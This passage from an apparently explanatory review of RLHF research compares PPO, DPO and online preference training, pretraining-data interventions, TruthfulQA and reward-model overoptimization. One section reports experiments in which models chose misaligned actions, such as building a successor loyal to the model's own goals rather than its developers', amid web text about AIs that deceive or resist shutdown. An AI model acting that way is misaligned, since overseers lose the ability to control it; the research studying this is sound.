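| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The model trained with PPO solved about three times as many competition problems as the prompted model, but the gain depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, imitation through SFT produced the whole improvement. The model solved 10.8% of introductory problems when prompted with worked examples, 30.0% with SFT, and 29.4% with PPO.

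These results are evidence against the view that a good prompt is always enough, but they do not quite refute the claim that the ability comes from pretraining. PPO can only reinforce programs that the policy already sometimes writes, and with five attempts per problem, it is hard to tell a model that has learned something new from one that just succeeds more often at what it could already do.

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) assembled six text-generation tasks, each with a reward computed by a program meant to approximate human preferences. Reinforcement learning generally did better than supervised training, and a variant of PPO that restricts which tokens the policy may choose was more stable than PPO. The researchers checked this with both automatic scores and human evaluations.

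So reinforcement learning can help without comparisons. Whether comparisons can help without reinforcement learning is a separate matter.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the policy's probabilities are the starting model's multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

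$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the formula recovers that reward from the policy's own probabilities. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy:

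$$\text{loss}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the deposit post example, the starting model writes the accurate summary with probability 0.05 and the vague one with probability 0.25. A labeler picks the accurate one. The policy starts as a copy of $\rho$, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of that choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.20, the accurate summary becomes twice as likely as before and the vague one 0.8 times as likely. At $\beta=1$, the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is then 2/(2 + 0.8), or 71%, and the loss falls to 0.34.

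This method needs only two networks, the policy and the frozen starting model, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used four. It also doesn't require generating text from the policy during training, which saves a lot of time.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57%. Human judges comparing the two directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did at least as well as best-of-n on summaries and on dialogue, where best-of-n chose among 128 responses.

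One of their baselines was a model fine-tuned to imitate only the winning summary from each comparison, ignoring the loser. It barely improved on the SFT model. DPO used the same comparisons, so its larger gain must have come from training the policy on what to avoid as well as what to write. This is good evidence that imitation leaves some of the labelers' information unused, at least when the winners are only the better of two mediocre summaries.

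### Whether PPO does better

DPO's results raised the possibility that reinforcement learning had never been necessary, though the PPO baseline may have been weak. On dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues could not find a prompt or sampling temperature that made a publicly available PPO model outperform Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depend heavily on implementation details. Their first version solved 18.0% of introductory programming problems, far below the SFT model it started from, which on its own would have suggested that PPO does harm. After they normalized the advantages, used much larger batches and let the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy, PPO solved 44.4%.

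They also identified a weakness in DPO. Its loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives the two outputs in a comparison, so the policy can lower the loss by moving probability to outputs that no labeler has seen. In the deposit example, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 for the two summaries would give the same loss as 0.10 and 0.20, but the policy would write something else 97% of the time. Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can reach in theory also minimizes DPO's loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimizes DPO's loss. PPO's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, so it also penalizes a shift toward unseen outputs.

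In practice the problem was worst when the comparisons contained text unlike the policy's own. On a safety dataset, a model fine-tuned on general instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. First fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the same dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Repeatedly generating new responses, labelling them with a reward model and running DPO again brought it to 99.9%, although the responses were less helpful than PPO's. The difference was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the two equal in the rest.

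Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets, then tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points out of 100.

| Ability | PPO's average lead over DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
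| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

Almost all of PPO's average safety lead over DPO comes from one dataset, which contains comparisons by volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. Training on those votes reduced safety with both methods, but more with DPO. PPO's coding lead is more consistent, though it is partly due to DPO making the models worse. Compared with the SFT model, DPO lowered coding scores by about 1.6 points, while PPO raised them by 1.3.

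The choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, a synthetic one with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness instead of one overall rating. None of the 14 changed factual knowledge by as much as a point, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. But the best ones raised truthfulness and instruction following by more than eight points each, starting from a model that already had far more SFT data than LIMA, so imitation had left room for improvement.

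Best-of-n sampling also removes the effect of the training algorithm, because it uses the reward model without changing the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the gain from best-of-n rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. The same replacement raised the average score of a policy trained with PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8, though its mathematics score rose by five points. This suggests that PPO failed to use much of the reward model's improvement. Best-of-n is still no substitute for training in a busy product, because it has to generate a new set of candidates for each request.

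### New outputs and old comparisons

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, including the loss, the value function and the source of the text. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) isolated the effect of the text's source by training policies with a method closely related to DPO. One version learned from a fixed set of comparisons. The other learned from pairs that the current policy had just written, with a model trained on the fixed set choosing the winner.

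They call the second version online, but nobody supplies new judgments for it, unlike in the online collection that Ziegler and colleagues tried on GPT-2, where labelers judged the new outputs. If the new outputs still help, fresh human labels can't be the reason.

The online policies reached a higher peak win rate than the offline ones on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. They also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, which if anything should have favored the offline one. Both eventually overoptimized. The win rates came from another model's judgments rather than people's, so the experiment shows an advantage in optimizing simulated preferences, and the gap could be different for real ones.

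Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Neither more varied data nor better responses in the fixed dataset explained it, and larger policies did not close it. DPO and related methods let a policy serve as a reward model, so a policy can also be tested on which of two responses people would prefer. The offline policies, trained on fixed pairs, were better than the online ones at this test but worse at writing responses. The offline method did improve when its dataset contained text close to what the starting policy would write.

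### Why a reward model could help at all

This is puzzling because both methods learn from the same comparisons, and fitting a reward model to them can lose information about what labelers prefer but can't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as DPO, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and that training finds the optimum in each case.

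Their experiments gave a different result. They used the Reddit comparisons and Pythia models, and trained with the DPO loss throughout so that only the data differed. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results. The online policies won clearly, by 10 to 12 points in one set of runs. A round of online training improved even a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

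The researchers tested several explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Gave both versions the same number of steps | Gap remained |
| A better hold on the starting model | Used the same penalty for both | Gap remained |
| Extra samples make the search easier | Nearly tripled the posts used for online training | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on one model's summaries | Online training still improved the DPO policy |

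Any of these may contribute, but none seems to be the main factor. A more useful clue was that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than a policy used as a reward model, although both started from the same network and saw the same data.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is simpler than writing, just as checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. If a rule for judging summaries is similarly simple, a network can learn it from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write summaries. Reinforcement learning then uses the rule to train a model to write, which takes computation rather than more labels. DPO has to learn to write directly from the comparisons, and there may be too few of them. On this view, the proof is correct but assumes unlimited success at training,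 and reinforcement learning's advantage comes from which solution a network finds from limited data.

If this explanation is correct, online training should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested two such cases. In the first, the policy had to summarize each post in two words, which left little writing to work out, and online training added about one percentage point at most. In the second, the preferred summary was whichever had the higher ROUGE-L score. Online training added nothing there, since a network would need to have learned the reference summary for every post to judge by that standard, and it could then simply write that summary out.

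Both results are consistent with this explanation, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE experiment, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary when it scores a new output, so it may have been inaccurate, and training against an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. A stronger test would use a task where the reward model is accurate but as complex as the policy.

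Results on model size also give some support to the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them. In best-of-n sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. This fits poorly with the results of Stiennon and colleagues, whose larger reward models were steadily more accurate on much the same data, although accuracy on held-out pairs is a different measure from success at picking one summary out of many.

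If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, as the researchers acknowledge. But they saw a roughly constant gap at every amount of data they tried. They take this to mean that the available comparisons are far too few to determine what good writing is. They also predict a larger advantage for tasks with many steps, such as those software agents perform. Developers' choices are consistent with this prediction, since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on their own outputs. But the controlled experiments, even those from 2025, used small open models of an earlier generation, so they don't measure how large the advantage is in current models.

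### New inputs and less variety

If a reward model learns a simple rule for good responses, RLHF should also hold up better than imitation on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the stages of training on summarization and instruction following. RLHF generalized better than SFT, especially when the test inputs were very different from the training inputs. This agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' result on news articles.

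However, Kirk and colleagues measured output diversity in several ways and found that RLHF reduced it substantially compared with SFT. This doesn't matter to a user who wants one correct summary, but someone who asks for ten story ideas may get the same idea repeatedly.

Under the formula for the best policy, outputs can become more or less varied, so this loss is not inevitable. In the deposit example, two samples from the starting model are the same kind of output 56% of the time. For the best policy, this falls to 35% at $\beta=1$, because the dominant kind becomes less common and the penalty is strong enough to preserve all three kinds. At $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 80%. Whether RLHF narrows the outputs therefore depends on how strongly developers optimize for the reward and how varied the starting model was. In practice, they usually optimize strongly enough to narrow the outputs.

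### Feedback in words

A choice between two summaries conveys at most one bit of information, whatever the training method. Another approach is to ask people for written feedback, which can convey more. A labeler who reads a summary of the deposit post could write, "Mention that the stain was there before the tenant moved in", which identifies the fault and how to fix it.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) used human feedback without optimizing a reward. A person commented on the model's summary, the model wrote several revisions based on the comment, and software picked the revision that best matched it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. They reported that only 100 comments were enough to produce summaries of roughly human quality. The training step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the human feedback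 served to improve the examples.

Comparisons are still useful alongside written feedback. In a larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues used a reward model trained on comparisons to select among the outputs of a model fine-tuned on revisions. The combination did better than either kind of feedback alone. Written comments also require a model that can already act on them, which GPT-2 could not have done reliably in 2019.

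## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The methods compared so far all start from a finished pretrained model, so comparing them shows how well developers can correct the model's defaults but not where those defaults come from. According to the mismatch claim, they come from the web text. If that is right, base models should repeat the web's faults, and do so more faithfully as they get better at predicting text. A model pretrained on different text should also behave differently, even if the rest of its training stays the same.

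### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, the test on which WebGPT and GopherCite did poorly, began as a test of base models. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two kinds of false answer. One kind occurs when a model hasn't learned something well enough, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. A better predictor would make fewer such mistakes. The other kind, which they called imitative falsehoods, are false answers that are likely in the training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, so a better predictor should repeat them more often.

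TruthfulQA tested models on 817 questions about subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, written to elicit false claims that models learn by imitating human text. The researchers wrote the questions and graded the answers themselves. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, but only 58% of its answers were true, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Answers counted as true if they asserted nothing false, which included answers such as "No comment". Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

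In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror."

As this example suggests, a small model can score well by giving uninformative answers. The multiple-choice version of the test rules this out, because the model only assigns probabilities to ready-made answers. Larger models did worse on this version too, and none was significantly better than random guessing.

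The choice of questions is another possible problem. The researchers dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, then used that experience to write 380 more, so the questions might exploit some quirk of GPT-3 unrelated to the web. Three checks count against this. GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to choose the questions, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models were more truthful than smaller ones. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference.

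*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that scores now seem to rise with model size rather than fall, even for base models, but leaves open whether this also holds for written answers. This contradicts the simple prediction that better predictors of web text repeat more misconceptions. Newer models may have seen the answers in training, since *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of TruthfulQA online. Developers may also have cleaned up their training text, or larger models may have become better at recognizing that a question about broken mirrors often comes from a page that debunks superstitions.

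The creators also found that base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability. This is consistent with the part of the mismatch claim about default behavior and with InstructGPT's earlier gains in truthfulness.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the benchmark's multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has only two options per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then correctly classified 68.9% of that version's answers as true or false from six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. Negation helped most, which is partly to be expected, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no".

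*BenchMarker* argues that counting every item a model answers correctly without seeing the question overstates the problem of shortcuts, unless one also checks why the model succeeded. Its own analysis cut the estimated share of TruthfulQA questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Safetywashing* (2024) asks whether truthfulness tests merely track general ability. These problems make small differences between recent models hard to interpret. They matter less for the 2021 finding, which rests mainly on written answers graded by people, where the model had no answer options to exploit.

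### Buggy code

Code can be evaluated without judging what is true, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded in the prompt by three examples of other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or no examples.

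Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples. The examples came from other problems, so Codex could still have written a correct solution to the new one. But like the buggy file in the earlier example, they were evidence that more bugs would follow.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a harder test, in which the fault is inside the program that the model has to finish. The researchers took correct solutions, reversed one operator (for instance, changing a plus to a minus), and kept the 1,896 cases in which the change made the program fail. The models did badly. This is less direct evidence about imitation, because even a model that does not imitate errors can fail if it doesn't detect the bug and work around it.

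### Marking text as good or bad

Finding the web's faults in a model is only indirect evidence that the web caused them. Korbak and colleagues tested the cause by changing how models learn from web text. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using the design of the smallest GPT-2. Software scored each sentence or line of code for one of three faults:

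- **Toxicity:** a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or offensive.
- **Personal information:** a detection program counted names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details.
- **Code style:** a checking program counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for the programming language Python.

The researchers compared plain likelihood training with five alternatives that use these scores.

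| Training method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | The model imitates it like any other text |
| Filtering | Researchers drop the worst documents and repeat the others to keep the number of tokens the same |
| Conditional training | It stays in, after a "bad" marker |
| Unlikelihood | Training makes its tokens less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less |
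| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores worse than a value function predicted |

In conditional training, software puts a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before each of the others. The model then learns to predict the markers and the text together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log\pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^n,x^n)$$

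Here $x^i$ is a segment of the document and $c^i$ is its marker. The model still learns vocabulary and facts from the bad segments, but it also learns which kind of text follows which marker. To get good text, the user begins the model's input with the "good" marker.

The marker helps because it adds a visible feature to the text, and a prompt can select text only by visible features. In the earlier example, a perfect predictor of the web, asked why summer is warm, answers correctly 20% of the time. Suppose a reliable fact-checker had put the "good" marker before the correct answers and the "bad" marker before everything else. A perfect predictor would then answer correctly every time after the "good" marker. If the software had scored only rudeness, the marker would do little to improve accuracy.

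Reward-weighted regression is closely related to RLHF. It multiplies the log-probability of each segment by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the segment's score. The best possible model under this objective gives each segment a probability proportional to its probability on the web times $e^{R/\beta}$. The best policy in RLHF has the same formula, but with the starting model's probability in place of the probability on the web.

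Reward-weighted regression did poorly in practice. Both regression methods reduced the faults only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. Conditional training did much better. When each model wrote 4,096 samples with no prompt, conditional training cut average toxicity by 92%, from 0.0141 with plain likelihood to 0.0011. Even with plain likelihood, the average sample had only a 1.4% estimated chance of being toxic, so for this fault the mismatch exists but does not show up in most unprompted text.

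Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing each fault, but it reduced general ability the most on two of the three tasks. The researchers measured general ability by how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3. Conditional training had the best overall balance between reducing faults and keeping general ability. It slightly outperformed plain likelihood training on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but did worse at writing programs that work.

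Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the correction could come later. They took the plainly trained models after 50% or 90% of the tokens and used the scores only for the rest of the training. For personal information, conditional training from the start ended with a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when correction began at 50% and 0.0023 when it began at 90%. They also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke the fault, improving them over ten rounds. The model trained with markers from the start took all ten rounds to become as bad as the late-corrected model was after one. It was more robust but still not safe, because its scores were still getting worse when the test ended.

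The researchers concluded that learning good behavior from the outset is better than learning bad behavior and then unlearning it. The experiment supports this for the methods they tested, but it did not compare better pretraining with RLHF. The scores came from classifiers and rules instead of people, and the same software that guided training also judged the results. The late correction used supervised methods (conditional training in the main comparison) rather than PPO on human comparisons. The researchers had tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Models corrected late also saw fewer scored tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effect of starting early from that of having more feedback.

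### Removing and rewriting unsafe text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used larger models (1.7 billion parameters) and changed the text more drastically. Classifiers rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5. Language models then rewrote the moderately unsafe text to explain the dangers or history involved. They turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

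All the models went through SFT that included examples of refusal, then a second round on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second round simulates a customer adapting a model for a harmless purpose. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. From the third row on, each version adds to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
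|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on unsafe text | 8.4% |

The tag is a warning that the software inserts at random points in unsafe passages, much like Korbak and colleagues' "bad" marker. During generation, a search procedure can discard continuations after which the model predicts the tag. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they introduced it in pretraining.

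Before the mathematics training, every version refused nearly all harmful requests, including the one pretrained on unfiltered text. Correcting that model after pretraining therefore worked, but the correction did not last through a little unrelated fine-tuning. Better pretraining mainly made the correction last. It barely changed the average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which was 42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models refuse too many harmless requests. Its introduction reports a modest effect, but its results section reports none.

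The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% does not necessarily contradict the success of filtering in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, because the two groups measured different things. Korbak and colleagues mostly measured how often a model produced bad text, and removing such text from the training data makes a model less likely to produce it. Maini and colleagues measured how a model responded to requests for harmful material. They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

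The largest improvements came from adding text, so they are better evidence that good examples help than that web text does harm. The refusal dialogues are also the kind of task output that developers normally supply in SFT. Their success suggests that such examples can be useful much earlier in training.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic text on purpose. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this they added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, so that the posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text. They trained each version twice.

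The table compares the version without 4chan posts with the 10% version. The scores are automatic toxicity ratings from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts that include hostile statements about minorities.

| Later correction | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
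| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The first row fits the mismatch claim, since more toxic training text produced a more toxic base model. After every kind of correction, however, the model trained on more toxic text was less toxic. The difference was small after SFT but large after DPO and after steering, which shifts the network's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Strong steering reduced the 10% version's toxicity further, to 2.63, but made it clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. When 4chan posts made up more than about 10% to 15% of the training data, toxicity after DPO or steering rose again.

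The formula for the best policy would not predict the DPO result, because with the same reward and the same $\beta$, doubling the starting model's odds of writing something toxic also doubles the best policy's odds. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so a correction aimed at toxicity also disturbs those. With more examples, the concept becomes more distinct and easier to suppress. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan posts.

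These were small models with one kind of fault, and the DPO training used UltraFeedback's synthetic ratings instead of human comparisons. Still, the experiment separates how badly a base model behaves from how hard it is to correct, which the usual argument treats as the same thing.

### Text about AI systems

The web also contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, and many are of machines that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model that is told it is an AI assistant picks up such behavior from these descriptions. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

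One version had most text about AI removed, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. Two others kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then posed scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but wrote none for the second set.

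| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence that web text causes a bad default, because the models had the same design but differed in the text about AI in their training data. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, as Maini and colleagues also found.

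The researchers then put all four models through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good behavior chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had seen extra examples of bad behavior also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan posts, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

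The comparison was somewhat unfair to later training, however, because the safety examples in the SFT and DPO data mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests, not deception or resistance to shutdown. Fine-tuning even made the model with good examples slightly worse. The questions were also simple choices between two actions, which may not predict what a model does in a long task, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Models trained with the added good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

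### Repairing the data, the model or both

The pretraining experiments confirm that web text causes some bad defaults, at least where the mismatch is in content. They provide much less evidence about the mismatch in form. A model that never insults anyone may still respond to a question with another question instead of answering it, and Maini et al. and Tice et al. still used SFT to turn their base models into assistants.

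Simply removing bad text is the least reliable fix. It made the base models of Korbak and colleagues and of Tice and colleagues behave better, but it made Maini and colleagues' models easier to misuse after fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that it can make later correction harder. The more successful methods kept the bad material and added a judgment of it: a marker, an explanation, or a story in which an AI system considers a harmful action and rejects it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 4chan posts had no such labels, and the judgment was added later through DPO.

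A reward learned from human comparisons can supply that judgment too, so the evidence favors using both better pretraining data and later training. Later training is still needed to make a model follow instructions, and better pretraining data can make its effects larger and more durable. How much RLHF would improve a model pretrained on the best data is unknown, because none of these studies reported results for PPO on human comparisons, and all used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

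Developers can combine good examples in pretraining with post-training without pretraining again from the beginning. Tice and colleagues also trained a model that saw their good examples only in the last billion tokens of training, about 1% of the total. After SFT and DPO, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such examples throughout.

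## Experiments on whether labelers' preferences track quality

Researchers have mostly judged RLHF by asking people which output they prefer, or by using software to imitate their choices. This measure can fail in two ways, and fixing one may not fix the other. The reward model may mispredict what labelers would choose, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard and got garbled summaries. Or it may predict their choices correctly while the labelers choose badly, as they did in 2019 when they rewarded copying.

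### The general course of overoptimization

Finding the point at which people stop agreeing with a reward model takes a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used another reward model instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized against each of these imperfect proxies and recorded the gold score as they did so.

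The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d)$$

The coefficients depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ and $a'$ set how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ and $b'$ set how much the proxy's errors reduce it. The formula for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples.

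The table uses invented coefficients, $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $a'=0.7$ and $b'=0.3$ for reinforcement learning. The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
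| 25 | 200 billion | – | 1.09 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.09 |

Best-of-n peaks at $d=a/2b$ (4 nats here), and reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{a'/b'-1}$ (about 14 nats). Best-of-n has a practical safeguard because drawing 200 billion samples is infeasible, whereas a long enough training run can reach 100 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at up to 1,000 samples per prompt. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, which is better evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

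Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Optimizing the proxy yields half the gain it appears to, but it doesn't lower the expected gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must err more systematically, and Gao and colleagues mostly blame outputs unlike any the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

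Their sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show both this effect and the weakness of the experiment. With 10 samples, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the right answer, "A sponge".

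Experiments with a simulated judge therefore cannot test whether the judge is right. The gold model is correct by definition, so any bias it learned from InstructGPT's labelers counts as quality. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also described these methods, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality.

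Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the maximum gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

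Aouad and colleagues also added random mistakes that changed a third of the labels, and the formula still fitted nearly as well. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, unlike mistakes that most labelers make in the same direction, which a simulated judge can't reveal.

### Length, tone and familiar phrasing

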